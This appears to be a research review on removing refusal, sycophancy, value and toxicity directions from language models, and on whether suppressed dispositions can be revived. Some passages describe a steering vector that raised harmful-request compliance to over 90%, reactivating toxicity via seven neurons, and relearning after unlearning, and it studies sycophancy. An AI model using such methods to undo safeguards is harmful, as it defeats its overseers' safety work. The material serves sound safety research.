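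### How many dimensions does refusal need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. Control here means that adding the directions produces the behaviour and removing them stops it, while the text stays coherent.

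By this standard, safety refusal needed only one dimension in the two small models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three ways of extracting the direction worked about equally well in the Qwen model, and two did in the Llama model. This is compatible with a single core direction, because several imperfect estimates could all overlap with it enough to work.

Wang and colleagues got very different results for refusal "in general contexts", where they instructed the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fission. Removing five dimensions had little effect on refusal in Llama and damaged the generated text in Qwen. Removing the directions for safety refusal also had little effect on this behaviour.

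This is the clearest case of refusals that survive the removal of an otherwise effective direction. But a model that refuses because it has just been instructed to may be using its general ability to follow instructions, which we shouldn't expect any "refusal direction" to cover. Wang and colleagues also extracted the two sets of directions differently. For safety refusal, they compared harmful with harmless prompts, before the model answered. For general refusal, they compared finished answers, so those directions may represent the content of a refusal more than the choice to refuse.

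### When a model asks instead of answering

*From Behavior to Mechanism* examines something closer to a value disposition. It tested Llama-3.3-70B on everyday requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of 100 such requests, the model asked for clarification instead of answering, which the study calls a "derail".

The study fitted a direction on half the requests, projected it out at every layer, and tested the model on the other half. It then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

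| Derails among 50 test requests | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The random edit changed the wording of most answers but hardly affected how often the model derailed, so the drop in derails is specific to the fitted direction. The 9 and 5 derails that remained could come from a second mechanism, or from part of a single mechanism that the fitted direction missed.

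The two fitted directions had a cosine of 0.82, which gives a rough idea of how much the fit could have missed. Suppose there is one true direction, and each half's estimate is that direction plus an independent error of the same size. Each estimate then has a cosine of √0.82, or about 0.91, with the true direction, and projecting it out leaves √(1 − 0.82), or about 42%, of the gap between the average vectors for derails and answers. The derail rate need not fall in proportion to that gap, but a remainder this large could plausibly produce a few derails without a second mechanism.

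Another result is consistent with the behaviour having a single core. In the study, subtracting a large multiple of the direction at one layer reduced the derail rate on the first split's test requests to zero. All the derails were therefore sensitive to this direction, although pushing strongly against a behaviour is not the same as removing it.

### Self-repair

Some of the behaviour that remains after an edit may come from the model compensating for the edit. When researchers switch off one part of a language model, later parts often change their output in ways that partly restore the original answer. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). Self-repair makes the removed part look less important than it was.

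Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, switched off individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text. Self-repair occurred across the models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes more than made up for the lost head's effect.

They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the final normalisation, which scales up what remains after an edit. For example, if an edit changes (3, 4) to (0, 4), rescaling turns it into (0, 5). The other involves small groups of neurons that counteract an earlier component. Suppose an attention head adds 10 to the score for "prison", a later neuron responds by subtracting 4, and the rest of the model adds 5, for a total of 11. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls to 5, a drop of 6 rather than 10,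 even though nothing new has switched on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this neuron. They had four models judge statements as true or false, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of each verdict, and varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it points to the opposite answer. Their law for a later component's contribution to the verdict is

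E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. With own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, it contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only those two states would think that a backup had switched on. As the signal falls, a real backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then rise, whereas a counterweight's should change in a straight line.

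Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to data from three strengths predicted each component's contribution at two other strengths to within a median of 9% of its range. The normalisation effect explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

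Other recent work suggests that released opposition explains only part of how models compensate for a removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. By the tenth, the heads that normally suppress copying had almost stopped doing so, as a counterweight account would predict. Other heads acted as backups, but only after full removal. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to these backups produced no such response, so the trigger must have reached them indirectly. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. These seem more like true backups. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) shows that compensation depends on what the removed block computed, not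 merely on the size of the disturbance.

Projecting out u at every layer stops later layers from writing u back in, but they can still compensate along other directions. For example, if some component normally softens a model's harsh recommendations, removing the harshness direction may also remove that softening. The answers would then remain harsher than the size of the edit suggests.

### One behaviour can bring out another

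Two behaviours can also be linked without sharing a direction. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone produced little change. But after further training only to explain science like Ducky, the models also began to discourage human friendships. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models that had this further training without the documents.

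Adding a direction to the residual stream had a similar effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, when the direction for each of three characters' first trait was added, the second trait appeared in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers. Hahm and colleagues suspected that the two traits' directions overlapped, so they projected the second trait's direction out of the first. The second trait still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. These are the highest rates from many combinations of layer and strength, with only ten test questions per trait, so the small differences before and after projection mean little. But overlap between the extracted directions evidently doesn't explain why the traits appear together.

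Hahm and colleagues removed the second direction only from the vector they added. Later layers could write it back, and may well have done so. If they did, projecting it out at every layer might break the coupling, but Hahm and colleagues did not test this. A developer who removes cruelty from a model could face the same problem if another trait, such as sarcasm, leads later layers to produce cruelty again.

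### One core or several mechanisms?

Some of the behaviour may survive the edit in these experiments because the model has several mechanisms for it and the edit removed only one. Alternatively, the behaviour may depend on a single shared core, and the edit removed a poor estimate of it.

A low cosine between two estimated directions is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the estimates can be poor and the choice of layer matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two standard estimates for the same contrast between refusals and wrong answers. The difference in means has 96% of its length in the plane where the vectors vary most, but the probe's direction has only 47%. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the refusal directions for English and Bashkir look unrelated at the layer chosen for English,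 with a cosine of −0.01, but the Bashkir signal peaks several layers later.

A crossed experiment could separate the two readings, and harsh punishment would suit it well. A researcher would collect harsh and lenient answers about courts, schools and workplaces, matched for the seriousness of the offence, then fit one direction for each setting and one for all three together. They would project each direction out at every layer and measure harshness in every setting on new cases, with random directions as a control. The two readings predict different results:

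| Measurement | One core, poorly estimated | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh answers that survive as the fitting data grow | Fall towards zero | Level off |
| Effect of the court direction on school cases | Approaches its effect on court cases | Stays clearly smaller |
| Removing what is left of the court direction after the joint one | Does no more than a random edit | Reduces harshness in court cases only |

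The last row is the most informative, particularly if the leftover part of the school direction conversely affects only school cases. Additivity alone would not be enough, as the toy example with four axes shows. Self-repair could also make the survivors level off, so the researcher should vary the strength of each edit, as Ahmad and colleagues did. A linear response would point to a counterweight, while a sudden rise would point to a backup.

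None of the refusal studies combines all of these measurements. The evidence so far suggests that a shared component accounts for most refusals that arise from the request itself. Matched prompts give similar directions for different kinds of refusal, and one well-chosen direction can suppress most refusals of several kinds. Knowledge refusals probably also have a smaller component of their own, and refusal on instruction seems to use a different mechanism. Much of the apparent variety among the eleven kinds, and perhaps all of the surviving derails, could come from how the directions were estimated.

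## What happens when the target is a human value?

Benevolence or a desire for power is harder to recognise than a refusal because it can show in almost anything a model writes. Very few studies project out the direction for such a value and then look at what the model does. Most add the direction instead to make the model express the value more strongly, which doesn't show that the model needs the direction to express it.

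### Building a value direction and scoring the result

Most of this work targets values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which has ten basic values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Later versions split them into 19 or 20. The theory places compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, close together on a circle and conflicting values, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides.

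To compute a direction for a value, researchers need answers that express the value and answers that don't. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built about 26,000 pairs of answers for 20 values, each pairing an answer that reflects a value with a neutral answer to the same question. A direction that separates benevolent answers from neutral ones may therefore partly represent talk about values in general.

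The standard test of the result is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and the model rates how similar it is to that person on a six-point scale. Han and colleagues, who computed directions for Schwartz's ten original values, also collected free-text answers to the same items and had GPT-4o score them from 0 to 10.

They compared the difference in means with the weights of a probe trained on the same vectors. The probes classified answers with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of about 0.95. But adding the probe's direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by only 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 0.88 and 1.45. This fits the earlier result that a classifier's weights can point away from the difference between the class averages. A developer who chooses a direction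 by probe accuracy may therefore choose a poor one to edit.

Which tokens of the answer go into the average also matters. A direction computed from only the middle five tokens of each answer raised scores by 0.13 points in the Qwen model and lowered them by 1.41 in the Llama model. Evidence of a value seems to be spread over the whole answer.

### Values a model shows unprompted and on instruction

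Han and colleagues computed two directions for each value, one from value-laden answers the model gave without any system prompt and one from answers it gave when a system prompt told it to prioritise the value. To see how far the two overlap, they subtracted from each direction its projection onto the other and steered the model with what was left. The table shows the average rise in Qwen2.5-7B's scores across ten values and five languages.

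| Direction added | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free-form answers (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The contrast was even sharper in the English questionnaire, where subtracting the overlap reduced the unprompted direction's effect from 1.86 to 0.23 and the prompted direction's from 2.44 to 1.31. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted direction contributes more that is unique to it. The free-form results support this asymmetry much less, because both directions keep about half of their effect there. Subtracting the overlap also shortens the vectors, so some loss of effect is expected in every case.

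The extra part of the prompted direction seems to have little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of ten values, and the differences were similar, with an average cosine of 0.476. They then added the average difference while giving models harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On one benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The shared component apparently makes models more likely to obey the system prompt.

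Suppose a developer tells a model to be harsh, computes a direction from its answers and projects out this prompted direction. The edit removes whatever the prompted and unprompted directions share, which may be a good deal of the disposition. It may also weaken the model's ability to follow system prompts on other subjects, though Han and colleagues only added these directions and never removed them. The part of the unprompted direction that lies outside the prompted one remains, and in free-form answers it could still drive the value about half as strongly as the full direction.

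A direction computed from unprompted answers matches a disposition better than one computed from instructed answers. But a model with that direction removed could probably still be harsh when instructed to be. That may suit a developer who wants the model to be able to play a harsh judge, but it also means that a single sentence in a system prompt might be enough to bring the harshness back.

The two directions also promote different words. The prompted direction for achievement mainly raises the scores of obvious words such as "success", while the unprompted one promotes a broader vocabulary. Some neurons aligned with the unprompted direction respond to mentions of personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even where the text doesn't name achievement. An output-space edit fitted on prompted answers would therefore mostly penalise the value's name and synonyms, much as the edits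 against emotions mostly penalised emotion words.

### Deleting and reversing a morality direction

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, did try to project a value out. They computed a morality direction from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones. Then they asked models to rate other sentences from morally wrong (−10) to morally virtuous (+10), with the edit applied at one layer at a time. The ordinary projection had no reliable effect on the ratings, so they doubled it:

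h″ = h − 2(h·u)u.

The doubled projection reverses the sign of the component along u instead of deleting it. In the first worked example, with u = (0.6, 0.8), the ordinary projection turned (7, 1) into (4, −3). The doubled version gives (1, −7), whose component along u is −5 instead of 5. The new vector is as long as the old one, and applying the formula again restores (7, 1). A doubled projection therefore destroys no information, and a new linear probe could read morality from the edited vectors as well as before by reversing the sign of one weight.

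Reversing this component in the middle layers lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the ratings had depended only on this component, the correlation should have become negative, with the model rating harmful acts as good. Most of the moral signal must have reached the ratings some other way.

Suppose a rating is the sum of a moral signal and some fixed noise, and that part of the signal is proportional to the component along u. A correlation of 0.92 means that the signal is 2.35 times as large as the noise, and a correlation of 0.68 means that it is 0.93 times as large. Deleting the component should give a ratio halfway between the two, 1.64, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. On these assumptions, a rough estimate is that 30% of the signal ran through the direction at that layer. Deleting the component would lower the correlation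 by only 0.07, which is easy to miss with a few dozen sentences.

Cho and colleagues are not sure why the ordinary projection failed, but suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly or very strongly. Each edit also covered only one layer, so later layers may have restored the component. Projecting the direction out at every layer would help to separate these explanations. Without that test, the experiment is weak evidence that a projection does not remove moral judgement.

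The ratings also tested moral knowledge more than a disposition, so even a complete success would have left open what the model does.

### Other kinds of good

The morality direction affected more than moral judgments. Even before any edit, Qwen2.5-7B mixed up different kinds of "good". It gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, but gave 9.29 to one about funding clean water. People's grammar ratings of such sentences showed no such effect. The model also priced objects lower when they appeared next to a misdeed.

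Reversing the morality direction raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and moved its grammar ratings closer to people's. Gemma-2-9B and a Mistral model showed similar patterns. Ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change.

A developer would need a control from a neighbouring kind of value to catch the change. If they ran only controls like the last ones, they might conclude that the edit affects nothing but morality. The side effect was an improvement in this case, but a developer can't count on that.

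Schwartz's circle suggests which other values an edit might disturb. Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards each of 20 values in turn and measured how often it then chose answers that reflected each of the other 19. When the steering directions were based on average differences between answers, steering towards a value raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones. These changes are relative, because the analysis first subtracts how strongly each value steers in general and how easily each one moves. A value counted as lowered may therefore have risen, but by less than the rest.

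Suppose the 20 directions formed a perfect circle in a plane, 18° apart. Adding the direction for power would strengthen the neighbouring values and weaken the opposite one. Projecting it out would also delete the gap between answers that express the opposite value and answers that don't, because opposite values lie on the same line and a projection removes the whole line. Power's immediate neighbours would keep about 31% of their gap (the sine of 18°), and only the values a quarter of the way round the circle from power would be unaffected.

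Real models fit this picture only loosely. In Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between difference-in-means directions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory's predictions before instruction tuning and 0.24 after. Three methods that optimise a vector for the desired answers steered about as well, but their vectors showed no significant correlation with the circle. So two directions can affect the target value similarly but differ considerably in how they affect everything else.

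### An attempt to isolate single values

Before measuring those similarities, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, which removes whatever the directions have in common. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) show how large this common part can be. They studied 21 values that employers may want a model to uphold, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. At first they contrasted answers that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario with answers that violated them all. The resulting directions were nearly the same, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94. At a cosine of 0.94, projecting out the direction for one value leaves only about a third of the gap for another.

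They address this by changing one value at a time. The model answers the same scenario twice, once with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and once with the target value omitted. A judge model keeps the pair only if the first answer complies with the target value, the second doesn't, and both comply with at least half of the other values. This cut the average absolute cosine to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

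Even so, the new directions did not control single values. Mittal and colleagues divided the change in the target value by the average absolute change in the others, so a ratio well above 1 would indicate selective control. The ratios were −0.53, −0.14 and 0.45, and the negative ones mean that steering towards a value made the model comply with it less. The test had only 16 scenarios per value. The low cosines may also be partly an effect of small samples, because the filter left Qwen with 384 pairs, about 18 per value, and noisy estimates tend to look unrelated.

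Targeting explicitly opposed values gives a similar result. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that in OLMo and Qwen models, the vectors for two rival frameworks both either moved the two frameworks' scores in the same direction or left them unchanged. If a direction meant for one framework also promotes its rival, it presumably represents something the two share, such as moral language.

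### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, is one of the few value-like dispositions for which researchers have compared a model's lapses with the same model's successes. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave five chat models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In the clearest case of sycophancy, the cue is a user's remark that the answer is probably C. Other cues include an irrelevant fact that suggests a wrong answer and a fake earlier turn in which the model appears to have already chosen a wrong answer.

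The researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. With the cue added, a question counted as flipped if the model switched to the suggested letter and as resisted if it kept the right answer. The difference between the average vectors of these two groups gives the direction for that cue. Nobody told the model to be sycophantic, so this contrast comes closer to capturing a disposition than one built from instructions.

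Subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction at every layer restored the right answer in 7.4% of the flipped questions for Llama, 13.2% for Mistral, 14.6% for Gemma, 15.7% for OLMo and 20.1% for Qwen. A random direction at the same strength restored less than 5%. The effect is therefore real and specific to this direction, but about 80% or more of the errors remained in every model.

The strength of the edit explains some of this shortfall. Gupta and colleagues chose a strength at which the models kept at least 90% of the answers they had already got right. On Llama, a stronger edit without that limit recovered 29.2%. The edit also subtracted a fixed amount rather than projecting out the direction, and we don't know whether a projection would have done better.

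Part of the remainder may lie in other directions. The cosine between the direction for following the user's suggestion and the direction for sticking to the model's own supposed earlier answer ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma, although the two mistakes seem much the same. On Llama, at the stronger setting, a direction fitted on a different cue recovered 21.9% of the errors on average. The cues therefore share some of their mechanism, but part of it is specific to each cue.

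The untuned versions of these models are a rough reference for what removal would look like. Four of the five flipped on less than 4% as many questions as their chat versions did, and no edit came close to that level.

All these figures come from single-letter answers. In a pilot experiment, Gupta and colleagues let models reason in writing before answering, and the direction for a cue was much weaker and largely orthogonal to the one from single-letter answers. Subtracting the single-letter direction might therefore have little effect on a model that reasons first.

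### A judgement or a letter?

In multiple-choice tests, a direction can also favour a letter instead of what the letter stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which some behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They computed directions from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept each direction fixed and changed only what the letters meant.

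With the original letters, adding a direction raised the score of the intended answer by 4.63 relative to the alternative, on a log-likelihood scale. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, adding the directions still shifted scores towards the original letters by 3.00, but lowered the score of the intended judgement by 0.33. Across all five reassignments, the shift towards the original letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, and the shift towards the intended judgement ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

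A small part of each direction produced nearly all of the letter effect. Gao and colleagues computed which changes to the internal vector most affect the choice between letters, and split each direction into a part made up of those changes and a remainder. The first part had only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. The effect also nearly disappeared when they took the directions from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options.

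If a developer projected out such a direction, the test could show a large drop in harsh answers simply because the model had lost its preference for C, even though the edit had removed little else. This would be the opposite of what happened in the toy example of the harsh model, where the edit missed the letter "B".

Some value directions don't have this flaw. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions labelled bad, OK or good, the directions followed the meaning under all five reassignments. On NormBank, a wider test also varied the row order and the symbols. Qwen's directions followed the meaning more than the letter in that test, while those of the other three models followed the letter more. A developer therefore has to run the check for each model and task.

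Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice scores with open answers, using published directions for two Llama 2 models. Adding the sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48, but judges rated the open answers 1.11 points more sycophantic. For refusal, the multiple-choice score rose a lot but open answers hardly changed. The two scales are not comparable, but the opposite signs for sycophancy show that effects measured in the two formats can differ in direction.

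### Political leaning

Projection itself has also been tried on political leaning. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes using a probe to find a partisan direction, then projecting it out while the model completes sentences. After the edit, the model gave a balanced completion to "Raising the minimum wage should be...", but it still gave a left-leaning framing to "Repealing Obamacare would be..." and "Packing the Supreme Court is...".

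The paper offers several explanations. Partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, some topics may lie closer to the chosen axis than others, or the leaning may always have been spread through the weights rather than concentrated on one axis. A handful of prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, and a direction taken from a probe may also have been a poor estimate. The paper says the edit weakens the leaning but doesn't guarantee neutrality, which seems right.

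Other studies steer models' political views without trying to remove them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the output of selected attention heads can move models towards a chosen ideology in several languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) uses a classifier's weights as the direction for steering models towards neutrality, then scores them on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire. A neutral score doesn't contradict the uneven result above, because a model can choose moderate answers and still frame a court reform in partisan terms.

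### From stated values to choices

A questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which can change while its behaviour stays the same. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, showed this with prompts instead of internal edits. They told three models to adopt personalities that were, for example, very agreeable or very dishonest. The models' self-reported traits changed as instructed. The tone of their writing also changed, but the gaps in tone between demographic groups did not reliably shrink, and stereotyped word associations barely changed. An internal edit might have a deeper effect than a prompt, but a questionnaire score wouldn't show whether it had.

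There is some evidence that value directions affect a model's choices as well as its words. Han and colleagues tested theirs on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which a player can gain by unethical means. Adding the power direction increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and adding the benevolence direction reduced both. But a model that behaves better with added benevolence may still have its original disposition to seek power, which is merely outweighed while the vector is applied.

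Asking for advice is closer to how people use chat models. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and asked Llama-3.1-8B for advice on behalf of 152 real people with known value profiles. A judge model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the person's own priorities. The average correlation was 0.131 without personalisation and 0.336 when they added the directions for the two values that mattered most to the person in that situation. Naming those values in a prompt instead gave 0.372, and doing both gave 0.478.

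The match was worst for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If so, the defaults persisted under steering, which is indirect evidence that a value disposition can persist after this kind of edit. The measurement is only moderately reliable, because the judge's ratings correlated at 0.48 with those of human readers.

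*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses a design that could test removal more directly. Each person or model answers the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then chooses between actions in everyday scenarios. The study correlates the two resulting profiles of ten numbers each, one for stated values and one for enacted values. A researcher could collect both profiles before and after projecting out a direction. If the stated preference for power disappeared while the choices stayed the same, the edit would have mainly changed how the model describes itself.

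## Can a suppressed disposition be brought back?

A disposition counts as removed only if it is no easier to bring back than to create from scratch. Researchers have mostly tested this on targets simpler than values: a single feature in a tiny network, toxic language, and facts that a developer wants a model to forget.

### Restoring one number

*Hidden not Deleted* describes an autoencoder small enough to trace completely. Its input is a list of 16 features, each present 10% of the time. An encoder compresses the list into four numbers, and a decoder rebuilds all 16 features from them. Sixteen features cannot each have a separate axis in four dimensions, so the experimenters made two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis.

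They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to keep B's output near zero while preserving the outputs for the other features. They measured how well B's output still detected B using AUROC, the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505.

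The decoder computes a score for B, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. After training, the total was below zero for nearly every input, so the output was zero. When the experimenters restored only the old bias, AUROC rose to 0.815, close to the roughly 0.85 that such networks reached before suppression. The recovery was still incomplete, and at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

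Projecting B's direction out of the four-number vector lowered AUROC to 0.499. No change to the bias could have raised it again, because the decoder no longer received any signal about B. But the edit also deleted A's signal, which lies on the same line, and the error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Linear erasure with LEACE did nearly the same damage. In this network, suppressing the output through training was reversible and left A's error unchanged.

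### Why a louder output is not enough

The experimenters also tried replacing B's score with its absolute value. Suppose the score is −0.6 plus half of B's strength minus half of A's. At a strength of 0.8, B alone scores −0.2 and A alone scores −1.0. Both scores are negative, so the suppressed detector outputs zero in each case. Raising the bias from −0.6 to 0 changes the scores to 0.4 for B and −0.4 for A, and the detector works again. Taking absolute values of the original scores gives 0.2 for B and 1.0 for A, so the output is larger when B is absent.

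In the real networks, this change brought AUROC to 0.159, far worse than guessing, and the average output for an empty input was 0.766. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and wrongly concluded that detection had returned. The same mistake is possible with values. A recovered disposition should appear where the original model had it and not elsewhere, so a model pushed into answering "prison" to every question, even questions unrelated to crime, has not regained its old severity.

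A failed recovery doesn't prove that the disposition was deleted either. When the experimenters let the encoder train as well, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a new linear probe on the four numbers scored 0.511. But a more flexible classifier built from decision trees scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The remaining signal was fragile, since a little random noise reduced that score to 0.502.

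Further training can also weaken what an edit has left behind. In another experiment, the network was trained only on the 15 other outputs, with B still present in the inputs. The length of B's direction in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was statistically independent of the other features, so its signal only interfered with them, and training reduced the interference. When B was set to zero in the inputs, its direction didn't change. Traces of a value might fade in the same way if nothing else in the model uses them. But harshness correlates with the seriousness of an offence and with much else that a model needs, so training is less likely to erode its traces.

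The autoencoder does not process text and has no layers between the edited vector and the output. When the experimenters added one more layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. A language model is much deeper, so restoring a single saved number is unlikely to bring back a disposition in one.

### Toxicity after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found similar suppression in GPT-2 medium, a small, old language model. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to write the preferred one. In their pairs, the preferred text was harmless and the other was toxic.

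They looked for the source of toxicity in the feedforward blocks. Each neuron i in such a block has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. For a residual vector x, the block's output is

σ(x·k₁)v₁ + σ(x·k₂)v₂ + …,

where σ is a nonlinear function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. Some value vectors closely matched a toxicity direction from a probe, and they raised the scores of swear words and insults.

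On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors hardly changed, and all of the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons fire.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started. The score alone would be open to the objection from the absolute-value test, since making seven swearing neurons more sensitive might make any text ruder. But the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, which suggests that the change did not make it swear everywhere. The evidence would be stronger if the toxic answers returned on the same prompts as in the original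 model.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, that these neurons explain little of how DPO works. In four models that had not been trained for safety, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the feedforward layers. Neurons that write towards toxicity became less active and neurons that write away from it became more active, whether their activity was initially positive or negative. Copying the shifts in all four groups, defined by write direction and initial sign, roughly matched DPO's effect.

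The two results are compatible, because a few neurons can be enough to bring toxicity back even if training didn't suppress it by switching them off. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could reactivate them. The small weight changes make that plausible, but their experiments reduce toxicity and don't test how easily it returns.

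### ProFS projects toxicity out of the weights

DPO was never meant to delete anything. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, tried to delete toxicity directly with a method called ProFS (projection filter for subspaces). It has three steps:

1. Take matched toxic and harmless sentences, subtract their internal vectors at each layer, and project the average harmless vector out of the differences.
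2. Find the few directions along which these differences are largest. GPT-2 medium needed two, and the larger models ten.
3. Project these directions out of the matrices that hold the value vectors, from a middle layer upwards.

The last step is the weight edit W′ = W − u(uᵀW) with several directions instead of one. With 500 pairs of sentences, this edit reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced it to about 36%. When the first step did not project out the average harmless vector, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense because the edit had also removed a direction used for very common words.

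The "robust" in the title refers to mistakes in the training labels. Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and harmless labels in up to half of the pairs, and ProFS still worked almost as well. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of the difference between its two examples, which doesn't affect the projection. DPO depends on that sign, so wrong labels make it less effective.

That kind of robustness has no bearing on whether the toxicity can return. The main experiments include no retraining of the edited models and no attempt to reactivate the toxicity. ProFS leaves the attention blocks, the lower layers and the token embeddings unedited, and all of these can still write along the deleted directions. The edited GPT-2 kept more than half of its original toxicity score, so any attempt to bring the toxicity back would start from a model that was still partly toxic.

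### Relearning as a test

Researchers in machine unlearning have a more systematic test. After the edit, they briefly fine-tune the model and check whether the forgotten material comes back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that this test is informative because harmless fine-tuning should not restore the material in a model retrained without it, but often does in a model that has only been through unlearning.

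Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks that learn logical formulas. Each formula has several clauses, and a clause is true when all its variables are true. The weights show which clauses a network has learned. The researchers made the networks forget one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on that clause. The second method trains the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one without showing it the clause, so of the three methods it comes closest to producing a network that never learned the clause.

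The table gives the median number of passes through the data that a network needed to recognise 80% of the clause's examples again, with a limit of 60 passes.

| Retraining data | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten clause | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| All clauses | 9 | 10 | Never |
| Only the other clauses | 37, in 46% of runs | 14, in 83% of runs | Never |

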